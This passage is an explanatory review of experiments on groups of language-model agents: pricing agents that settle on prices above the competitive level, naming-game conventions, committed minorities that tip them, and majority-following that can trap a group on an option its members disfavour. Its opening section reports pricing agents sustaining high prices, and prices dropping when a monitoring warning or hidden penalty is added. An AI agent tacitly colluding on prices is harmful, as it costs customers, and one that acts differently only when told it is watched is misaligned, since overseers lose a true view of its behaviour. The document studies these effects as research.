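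A replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), also casts doubt on this explanation. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of runs above the competitive level, compared with 29% for the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues had found that agents responded more to a rival's last price with the profit prompt. Garra found the reverse, so the prompt that led to higher prices also led to weaker retaliation.

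### Do high prices survive when the sellers differ?

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several differences using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that aim for long-term profit | 22% |
| One long-term, one short-term | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
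| A larger and a smaller model, both long-term | 21% |

High prices are therefore less robust than experiments with identical sellers suggest, although a difference in model size barely changed the final price. Adding sellers had an uneven effect. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three long-term sellers but only 3% above it with five.

### The partner's moves or the game's description?

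To find out whether the game's description or the record of past moves changed an agent's behaviour, an experimenter has to vary one and keep the other fixed.

Akata and colleagues changed how they described the game to GPT-4 but kept the scripted player's moves the same. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again after that player's single defection. Renaming the options, reordering them or adding a cover story made little difference.

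The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict. When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt by telling the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69, even though this should have made future retaliation less of a deterrent and so lowered prices. The short-term goal in Keppo and colleagues' experiment did lower prices, so the agents may need a more explicit instruction.

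Other comparisons keep the agent's instructions fixed and change its partner. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents with the profit prompt charged less when their rival had the undercutting prompt than when both had the profit prompt. They could not see the rival's prompt, so they must have been responding to its prices.

Bichler and colleagues give two examples, though each is a single run. In one, the rival was a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From round 3, the language-model agent matched the rule's price. Customers split evenly between equal prices, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the maximum price in round 21. In the other, the rival was a learning algorithm that kept its price just below the agent's. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price.

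An agent's own profits can also change its behaviour. Garra secretly deducted a penalty from the profits of sellers that kept prices above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, the average price had been 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The penalty cut this to 8%, while a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market cut it to 24%. With seven runs per condition, the difference between the penalty and the warning is uncertain.

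Prices also depend on how the prompt presents the record of past rounds. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the round-by-round record with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Merely shortening the record did not lower prices. Prices can stay above the competitive level even when the rival's price is hidden. In one run, the rival often charged a high price, and an agent that couldn't see this still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

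When both sellers get the same prompt, the effect of its wording is hard to separate from the effect of the other seller's moves. The wording influences each seller's first prices, which enter the other's history and influence its next price. By round 300, some of the gap between markets with the profit prompt and markets with the undercutting prompt may come from how the sellers responded to each other.

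## How does a population settle on a shared convention through paired encounters?

Two agents that keep meeting can settle on a choice because each has a record of what the other did. In a larger group, an agent's next partner may have spent its last few rounds agreeing on a different choice with another agent. Some agents have to give up the choices they agreed on before the whole group can share one convention.

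Researchers study this process with the *naming game*. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Luc Steels developed it to test whether a language can organise itself, and Baronchelli and colleagues published a simpler version in 2006. In this version, each agent is a small program that keeps a list of words for one object. A speaker says a word from its list. If the hearer has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. As random pairs repeat this exchange, the whole group ends up with one shared word.

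### The rules for language-model agents

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced these programs with language models. For each encounter, the experiment's software picks two agents at random. Each agent gets the prompt described earlier, with the same payoffs (100 points for a match, minus 50 for a miss) and a record of its own last five encounters. Each then chooses a name from a freshly shuffled list without seeing the other's choice, and the software adds the result to both records.

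Agents get no points for agreement across the group, and the prompt doesn't mention a group. An agent's record can therefore present the moves of five different partners as if one player had made them all.

### Four agents over three rounds

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how an agent running one model, Llama 3.1 70B, chooses between the letters Q and M in its first few encounters. With no past encounters on record, it showed no clear preference. After that, it usually chose whatever its last partner had said.

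| The agent's record | Chance of repeating the partner's last letter if that was M | The same if it was Q |
|---|---|---|
| One miss | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| One match | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Miss, then another miss after switching letters | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Match, then miss | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Miss, then match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two matches on the same letter | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Suppose four such agents play three rounds. In round 1, their records are empty, so their choices are nearly random. Agent 1 says Q and Agent 2 says M, so they fail to match. Agents 3 and 4 match on M.

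In round 2, Agent 1 meets Agent 3. Agent 1 has just failed to match a partner who said M, so it switches to M with probability 0.951. Agent 3 has just matched on M and says it again with probability 0.990, so they very likely match. Meanwhile, Agent 2 meets Agent 4. Agent 2 has just failed to match a partner who said Q, so it almost certainly gives up M, although M is the letter that is spreading. Agent 4 sticks with M, and they fail to match.

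In round 3, Agent 2 meets Agent 3. Agent 2 has missed twice, most recently against an M, so it returns to M with probability 0.848. Agent 3 also says M, so they probably match. Agent 4 meets Agent 1, which says M. But Agent 4's last partner, Agent 2, said Q, so Agent 4 switches to Q with probability 0.841, even though everyone else now uses M. Agents 4 and 1 therefore probably miss. If they do, Agent 4 will probably return to M, because its latest miss was against an M.

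Misses therefore spread a popular letter to agents that don't use it yet, but they also sometimes cause agents to stop using it. The popular letter usually becomes the convention because an agent is more likely to meet another agent that uses it.

### Twenty-four agents and ten names

The main experiment used 24 agents, ten letters and four models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, agents rarely matched and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter quickly became dominant. By round 15, groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had settled on a single letter. A round contains enough encounters for each agent to take part at least once on average.

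Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet as options, and the groups still agreed. The test with 200 agents is more convincing because agreement took a similar number of rounds, even though agents in a group that large rarely meet the same partner twice. In the test with 26 letters, agents already preferred "A" on their own, so the group had little left to settle.

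Agents that start with the same preference can easily look as if they negotiated a convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and ten of them formed conventions. With five of these ten, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty encounters. All the agents saw the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled it separately for each agent, these five models still formed conventions, but took 75 to 129 encounters instead of 50, the minimum that the test for a convention could detect. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list order can't explain their results.

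Small changes to the prompt can also determine whether a convention forms. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed one with the standard prompt but always did when given a self-interested persona.

People can reach a convention through paired encounters too. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli. Groups reached a common name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when people met only their neighbours along a line or only four partners in a random network.

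Passaro and colleagues simulated agents from the measured responses of four language models, and most of these groups did reach agreement even when each agent had only four fixed partners. For one of the models, QwQ-32B, agreement took between 1.3 and 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. The simulated agents had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 rounds, so the contrast with people may just reflect an easier task and more time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a harder version of the task, with ten letters to choose from and 16 agents, each with three fixed partners. In some of their networks, the group stayed split between several letters.

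### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

If the letters are interchangeable, each should become the convention about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with the letters Q and M, running 40 groups of each model.

| Model | Agents with an empty record that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
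| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The group results for the three Llama models clearly differ from an even split, while none of the percentages in the middle column differs significantly from half. The evidence for a collective bias in Claude is weaker than Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest when they report one in all four models. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, and fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on which names the agents choose between. Llama 3 groups settled on X over Y and on Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but on F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

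The table of Llama 3.1's responses shows that its bias toward M appears after two encounters. After one encounter, it treats the two letters nearly the same, keeping its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switching 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible records, it chooses M 48.7% of the time, again not significantly different from half. After two encounters, it chooses M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight likeliest records.

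Four of the eight records account for about 97% of this lean. If the agent treated the letters alike, the two numbers in each row of the table would be equal. They are nearly equal when the agent's two partners said the same letter, but differ in the four records where one partner said Q and the other said M, which happens after two misses or after a match followed by a miss. The two records with two misses account for nearly 80% of the lean.

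These are also the records that give an agent the least guidance. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices with two standard models of learning. In *fictitious play*, a player chooses the option its partners have used most often. With the naming game's payoffs, the value of a letter is

U = 100b − 50(1 − b)

where b is the share of remembered encounters in which the partner chose that letter. In reinforcement learning, a player instead prefers the option that has earned it the most points. Fictitious play described Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices well. If Llama 3.1 follows a similar rule, then a record with one Q and one M from its partners gives both letters b = 0.5, and the rule produces a tie. Something else has to break it. After a match and a miss, the agent mostly goes with the more recent letter. After two misses, its lean towards M is strong enough to compete with that habit.

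A 56.3% preference for M can decide the outcome in all 40 groups because it grows as agents interact. If two agents each choose M with that probability, they match on M 32% of the time and on Q 19% of the time. Agents almost always repeat a letter after a match, so the next round starts with a stronger preference for M. Later rounds may not follow this calculation, because agents will have had different numbers of encounters and will have longer records. Flint and colleagues later found that the strength of the bias also depends on group size.

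Flint Ashery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had caused the asymmetry. They tested the version of Llama 3.1 without this training on two random six-character strings, which it chose almost equally often when its record was empty. After one encounter, it chose one of the strings 63% of the time on average, so an asymmetry can exist without fine-tuning. But the record hardly affected this version's choices. Even after a match on the other string, it chose its favoured string 53% of the time. A group of such agents might not reach agreement, so the result does little to explain how the fine-tuned groups did.

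### Do agents need a reward to agree?

In *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), Anagnou and Salge argue that the conventions in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment follow largely from a payoff the experimenters supplied. The experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention when they have a reason to, but not what they would do without one. They suggest testing whether the convention disappears when agents have no way to reward or punish each other.

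Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ran a game without points. The prompt said only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, and mentioned no reward or goal of agreement. One agent, the speaker, chose one of three meaningless five-letter labels, and a second agent added it to a record of the last 20 labels it had heard. Groups of 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that started with empty records still came to agree on one label, which varied from run to run.

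A group can agree on a label without being rewarded for it. Suppose each agent repeated a random label from its record. Some labels would become rarer by chance, and one that vanished from every record could never return. The group would eventually agree even though no agent was trying to. Language models speed this up because they tend to choose the most common label in their record more often than its share of the record would predict.

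Models differ in how strongly they amplify the majority label in their record, and this affects which model's label wins in a mixed group. Minegishi and colleagues put 12 agents of a larger model together with 12 of a smaller one from the same family, and filled each agent's record with its own model's label. The larger model's label won 67% of the time in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude 5 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage. They attribute the larger models' advantage to stronger amplification, which keeps those models repeating their own label for longer while the smaller models adopt it.

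These results make it doubtful that the points are necessary for conventions to form in the original game. They don't settle the question, because Minegishi and colleagues used newer models, longer records and a game in which only the listener's record changes. A direct test would be to delete the payoffs from Flint Ashery and colleagues' original prompt.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention?

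Once a group has agreed, its agents' records contain only matches, and most groups keep the convention indefinitely. To test how firmly they hold it, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups with every record full of matches on one letter, then added a *committed minority* of agents that always said the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent encounters were matches on the minority's letter.

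A simple calculation shows why a minority can be enough. Suppose each ordinary agent says whatever most of its last five partners said, and committed agents make up a share p of a large group. If a share x of all agents currently says the new letter, the chance that at least three of five random partners said it is

F(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

The group is stable when x = p + (1 − p)F(x). If p is 10%, it can stay at about x = 11%, so the committed agents have converted almost nobody. If p is 15%, it can stay at about 20%. Above roughly 16.5%, the only stable point is x = 100%, because every agent that switches makes the others more likely to switch, and this continues until the whole group has changed.

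Real agents don't follow the majority of their record so strictly, and their thresholds vary widely.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For the Llama models, the letter that groups favour is also harder to displace. Llama 3.1 is the extreme case. When every agent's record held only matches on Q, the group moved to M with no committed agents at all. The earlier table suggests how. After two matches on Q, an agent still said M 1.1% of the time, whereas after two matches on M it said Q only 0.1% of the time. Each slip causes a miss, and the partner often switches to the new letter. Slips towards M are therefore both more common and more likely to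 spread. (Agents in a settled group remember five encounters rather than two, so the exact rates will differ.)

Llama 3's low thresholds are not directly comparable with the others because its agents remembered only three encounters and the result comes from three runs per letter instead of ten. In the simple calculation, shortening the record from five encounters to three lowers the threshold from 16.5% to 11%, because a few unlucky meetings can fill a shorter record more easily. The shorter record may therefore explain some of the difference between Llama 3 and the other models.

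Passaro and colleagues provide a more even comparison, with simulated groups of 10,000 agents that all remember five encounters. Their words came in eleven pairs such as "he" and "she". These are the median thresholds when anyone can meet anyone, leaving out conventions that collapsed with no committed agents:

| Model | To overturn the word the group favours | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
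| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

The threshold still depends heavily on the model and the word, so uneven conditions don't fully explain the spread in the original study. It also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. In the most uneven network, where a few agents have far more partners than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones.

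In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues found that a committed minority could overturn a convention once it reached about 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf gives the human range as 21 to 25% and reports that all seven models with a measurable threshold fell outside it, two at 20% and five at 30% or more. The two at 20% are hardly different from people, though, since the gap between 20% and 21% in a group of 24 is less than one agent. Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite estimates from outside the laboratory that range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, so 25% is not a constant of human behaviour. The language models look unusual in how much their threshold can change when the two letters trade places. It is unknown whether people would show a similar asymmetry, because the human experiments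 were not designed to look for one.

### Are the models just recalling the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions arise spontaneously. One objection concerns the experiment's code, and the other concerns the models' training data.

Critics point out that the code used by Flint Ashery and colleagues contains the naming game's deletion rule, under which agents discard all other words after a match. They argue that an agent would then have to repeat the matching word, which would make the group's convergence trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the rule is a standard part of the game and that it acts on pairs, and different pairs may have agreed on different words.

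Their data are a better answer to the objection than this defence. An agent left with only one word could not abandon it unprompted, yet whole groups of Llama 3.1 agents gave up Q when their records contained nothing else. The later experiments also suggest that the rule is unnecessary. Many of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups moved towards agreement even though their agents had only a plain list of recent encounters, including matches and misses, and could choose any of the ten letters after a match.

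The objection about training data is harder to dismiss. These models probably learned from the literature on coordination games, so they may recognise the game and reproduce its known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had matched. Many also predicted convergence, though less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg argue that using unfamiliar symbols as names would not help, because models would still recognise the game from its structure.

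Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models' answers apply to a different game. Models given the rules always described a game with one other player. GPT-4.1, for example, predicted that rational players would "lock in" to the first choice that matched. That strategy works for a pair, but if everyone in a group followed it, different pairs would lock in to different words and the group would never agree.

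The response table supports this reply. After a match followed by a miss, Llama 3.1 switched to its latest partner's letter 84% or 94% of the time, depending on the letter. This readiness to switch from a letter that had worked before allows the group to converge. However, both sides asked their questions with no past rounds in the prompt. An agent whose record shows its supposed partner changing letters erratically might draw a different conclusion, just as several people in the 2015 experiment said they had guessed that their partner had changed.

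Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents following a remembered script would ignore a committed minority. This argument is less persuasive, because an agent that had learned to match its partner would also adapt when its partners started saying something else, and the 2018 experiment on committed minorities could itself be in the training data. Their results for particular names and models are better evidence, because nothing in the literature on naming games implies that M should be favored over Q, that Llama 3.1 should drop Q unprompted, or that Llama 2 should need a committed group making up 67% of the population.

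Each of Passaro and colleagues' simulated agents is a table of a model's measured responses, with no access to any article about how such games end. Yet groups of these agents closely reproduce the behavior of groups of real models. So the group's agreement follows from how agents respond to a handful of past encounters, and doesn't depend on any agent knowing that agreement is coming.

That leaves open where those responses come from. Barrie and Törnberg have shown that the models know the game, so convergence alone is poor evidence that the models worked out how to coordinate. They have not shown that this knowledge produces the behaviour, and when Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised each experiment, the answers did not predict how the models had behaved in it. Flint Ashery and colleagues have good evidence that the collective bias and the tipping points arise through interaction,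 by which they mean that local encounters produce a pattern nobody imposed. This would be true even if every agent had learned from a textbook to copy its partner.

One way to test whether agents are recalling a known experiment is to change the payoffs so that the familiar result loses points. If mismatches earn the reward, an agent seeking points should avoid its partner's last word, while one reproducing the familiar result should keep repeating it. Bin Tareaf included such a version and reports that convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". If this means that agents kept matching even though they lost points, they weren't simply playing for points. But this test can't show whether they were recalling an experiment or copying recent words out of habit.

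A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same text, except that one training set leaves out everything about coordination games and conventions, and then compare their responses to every possible record. If the responses were nearly the same, recall of that literature could not explain the conventions. If only the model trained on that literature switched to its partner's word after a miss, Barrie and Törnberg would be right about the most important step.

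## When does a group follow its majority, even against its members' own preference?

An agent in the naming game learns about its group one partner at a time. If every agent can instead see what all the others currently choose, its response may depend almost entirely on the size of the majority. Researchers can measure that response and use it to calculate what the whole group will do.

In *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) ran an experiment on this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents start with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". The experiment's software picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents' current opinions, each next to a random name. The prompt describes the other agents as its friends and asks which opinion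 it wants to support. The answer becomes the agent's new opinion, and the software picks another agent.

Unlike in the conformity tests, neither answer is correct, and each choice changes what the next agent sees. The prompt includes no reward or instruction to agree. Agents don't remember earlier choices, and the list omits the agent's own current opinion, so an agent can't deliberately stick to its last choice.

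In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never reached full agreement, and Llama 3 70B agents reached it in some runs.

### The majority force

To describe the state of a group, De Marzo and colleagues use its average opinion:

m = (agents with the first opinion − agents with the second) / all agents

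An even split gives m = 0, a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and full agreement gives m = 1 or m = −1. For each value of m, they measured P(m), the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The results closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most of its peers hold. The formula is the same as softmax with two options and a score difference of 2βm at temperature 1, so each extra supporter adds the same amount to an option's score.

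| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | An 80% majority | A unanimous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |

De Marzo said in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that every model follows this law. The preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no measurable majority force and leaned slightly against small majorities.

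Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, which treats each atom as a tiny magnet that points up or down. Each atom tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat makes it flip at random. A high β corresponds to a cold magnet, in which the atoms line up easily.

The formula is a logistic curve, which statisticians fit to many kinds of choice. Most responses that rise smoothly with the majority would lie close to such a curve, so the good fit doesn't mean that language models resemble atoms. The comparison is useful because physicists have already worked out how a large group that follows this formula behaves.

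### Two thresholds for agreement

The first threshold is β = 1, above which a small majority tends to grow and below which it tends to disappear. When agents choose again, their new opinions average tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small, and the group's m moves towards that average. Suppose 55 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.1. The new choices average about 0.20 if β = 2, so the majority grows, but only about 0.05 if β = 0.5, so it shrinks.

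A growing majority levels off where m = tanh(βm). For β = 2, this happens at m = 0.96, when about 98% of the agents agree. Getting the last 2% to agree at the same moment is harder and depends on the group's size.

Suppose a group of N agents has just become unanimous. The next agent will break ranks with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1), so if everyone chose again there would be about N/(e^(2β) + 1) dissenters. That comes to roughly one dissenter when e^(2β) = N, or

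β = ln(N)/2

The group often has no dissenters when β is well above this value, and is unanimous only rarely, by chance, when β is well below it. De Marzo and colleagues get the same threshold by comparing the random fluctuations in m with its distance from full agreement. The threshold is about 2.0 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

### How large can a unanimous group be?

Larger groups need a stronger majority force, but in most of the models De Marzo and colleagues tested, the force weakened as the list of agents got longer. They define a model's *critical group size* as the size at which its β has fallen to ln(N)/2. ScienceAlert gives these figures from the published version:

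| Model | Release | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | about 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | over 1,000, the largest group tested |

All four models are now more than two years old. The figure for Llama 3 70B may apply only to the original prompt, because its response curve was very different with two of the five wordings De Marzo and colleagues tried.

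Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, tended to have a stronger majority force in groups of 50 (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation with the amount of text a model can take in at once was weaker (0.49) and not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that memory alone sets the limit, though the sample was small, with ten models from three companies.

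At Llama 3 70B's critical size of 30, β is about 1.7, and the formula predicts that on average 96% of the agents still agree. The one or two dissenters keep changing, because agents without access to their own last choice can't stick to it. The majority disappears only when β falls below 1. The formula therefore predicts a milder outcome than AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, which describes a group beyond its limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

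The press coverage also compares these group sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. Maintaining relationships is a very different task from picking the same letter as everyone else on a list, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether language models coordinate better than people.

### Do the agents misread long lists?

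In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the critical size is a limit on reading long lists. He gave De Marzo and colleagues' prompt to six models and found that a 75% majority had the same effect at every list length. As the list grew, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B responded less to weaker majorities. DeepSeek-chat's response didn't fade, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities at every length. When Itkin added the number of supporters on each side to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's majority force no longer fell as the list grew.

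De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They gave models a plain sequence of the letters k and z, each making up between 40% and 60% of the total, and asked which was more frequent. GPT-4o answered correctly 82.5% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed majorities, scored 84% and 80%, though the version tested was slightly later than the one in the main experiment.

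GPT-4o's counting corresponds to a β of about 6.5, the majority force at which an agent would pick the majority letter 76% of the time on such sequences. Its measured majority force had already dropped to about 2.2 with 80 agents, so GPT-4o can count 501 letters far better than we would expect from that force. However, the sequences had no names, which probably made them easier to read than the lists in the main experiment.

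In a more direct check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, not which one it supported, and its accuracy didn't decline as the group grew. Itkin counts this in favour of his explanation because it shows that long prompts don't harm the model's answers in general. But if GPT-4o couldn't read long lists, it should have got worse at this question too. Both sets of results fit a different explanation: GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to, but does so less reliably when the question is about its own choice. When the prompt includes the totals, GPT-4o doesn't have to work out the majority itself.

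Itkin also defines the critical size differently, as the point where β falls below 1. De Marzo and colleagues used the same definition in an earlier version of their paper and found critical sizes of about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. The two definitions can give very different sizes for the same model. DeepSeek-chat's β stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was, so Itkin gives it an infinite critical size, but the ln(N)/2 rule would give about 45. In a group of 1,000 such agents, around 97% would agree at any moment, but they would almost never all agree at once.

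Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900, but warns against comparing his figures directly with the earlier ones, partly because his method overestimates β in small groups. The finding that β declines in some models but not in others is more reliable. It also fits later results for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, whose majority force stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The decline may therefore occur mostly in older models.

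### Adding the agents' own preference

De Marzo and colleagues chose meaningless letters to keep the agents' preferences out of the experiment. They also swapped the two letters at random between prompts, so that any small preference would cancel out. When they tried "yes" and "no" instead, models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping didn't help.

Most real choices are more like "yes" and "no" than like k and z. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a preprint from May 2026, De Marzo, Garcia and three colleagues added a second number, h, for the agents' bias:

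P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first option and has the same effect as raising m by h. In a group of 50, a bias of h = 0.2 has the same effect as five more agents switching to the first option. In the magnet, h corresponds to an outside magnetic field that pulls every atom the same way.

The researchers estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, using groups of 50. Most pairs were political or social, such as gun control and gun rights, but a few were pairs like pizza and pasta. The agents always saw a list of peers, so h describes their preference when those peers are evenly split, which may differ from their preference in the solo condition.

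The preprint calls a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite of its default opinion, the one it would settle on if its members started evenly split. For example, a group that would normally choose pizza but has settled on pasta is misaligned.

### When can a group get stuck?

On average, a group stops moving when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is above 1 and there is no bias (h = 0), this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side, and an unstable one at m = 0. The unstable solution is a tipping point, because a group on either side moves away from it. A positive h moves the tipping point below zero, towards the stable solution on the disfavoured side. If h is large enough, these two solutions meet and vanish, and a group that starts on the disfavoured side moves all the way to the stable solution on the favoured side.

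To find the value of h at which this happens, plot both sides of the equation against m. The left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is an S-shaped curve. The two solutions meet where the curve just touches the line, so the curve's slope there must also be 1. At any solution, the slope of the curve is β(1 − m²), which gives

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Putting this m back into the first equation gives the boundary:

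h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

Suppose β = 2 and 95% of a large group hold the option they like less, so m = −0.9. If h = 0.2, the agents' next choices average tanh(−1.4), or −0.89, and the group settles at m = −0.87, with about 94% still holding that option. If h = 0.3, the next choices average tanh(−1.2), or −0.83, and m keeps rising until about 99% of the group hold the option they prefer.

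The two groups don't differ much in their members' preferences. With evenly split peers, an agent would choose its favoured option 69% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second. The second group takes about ten choices per agent just to get back to an even split, so someone who stopped the experiment early might wrongly conclude that the group was stuck.

A stronger majority force can trap a group even when its members' preference is very strong:

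| Majority force β | Largest h at which a group can get stuck | Chance that an agent picks its favoured option when peers are evenly split, at that h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

Physicists call such a state *metastable*, because it can last a long time without being permanent. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the tipping point is at m = −0.43, where about 71% of the agents hold the disfavoured option. A run of unlikely choices can push the share below that level. A rough calculation suggests this would take around a hundred choices per agent in a group of 50, and far more in a much larger group.

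### How common are these states?

The preprint's main example is a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the agents always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option. When 45 started there, virtually every run ended there. When the same model chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group returned to renewable energy from any starting split. Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to self-identification in the first choice.

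The researchers then used the formula to work out which pairs could trap a group. These made up more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had a weaker majority force and fewer such pairs.

The test of the boundary used 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups below the boundary mostly stayed on that side, while those above it returned to their default. This is good evidence that the formula describes these groups, but the test was fairly easy because the agents have no memory and all see the same opinions apart from their own, so hardly anything besides m can affect what they do. Agents that remember past rounds or see only a few peers might behave differently.

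The percentages depend on which opinion pairs the researchers chose, so they don't measure the share of real decisions in which a group could follow its majority against its members' own preference. They also depend on the prompt. The response stayed S-shaped across five wordings, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

The percentages also don't show how often a group would end up in such a state. In the Gemma experiment, the researchers set the starting majority, and groups that started evenly split never got stuck, although Dolan writes that groups fall into these states because early interactions create a false majority. A group needs some outside reason to start on the disfavoured side. In a plausible example from ScienceAlert, coding agents might keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they are working on.

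The preprint predicts that the problem will get worse as models improve, because more capable models tend to follow majorities more closely. Its evidence is mixed. The larger model had the stronger majority force in all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. More capable models may also have stronger preferences, which make a group harder to trap. The larger model's bias was slightly stronger in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

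### Why a temporary minority can have a lasting effect

The outside push can come from committed agents. In the naming game, researchers kept the committed minority in place and counted how many committed agents were needed to overturn a convention. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also reports what happened after the committed agents left.

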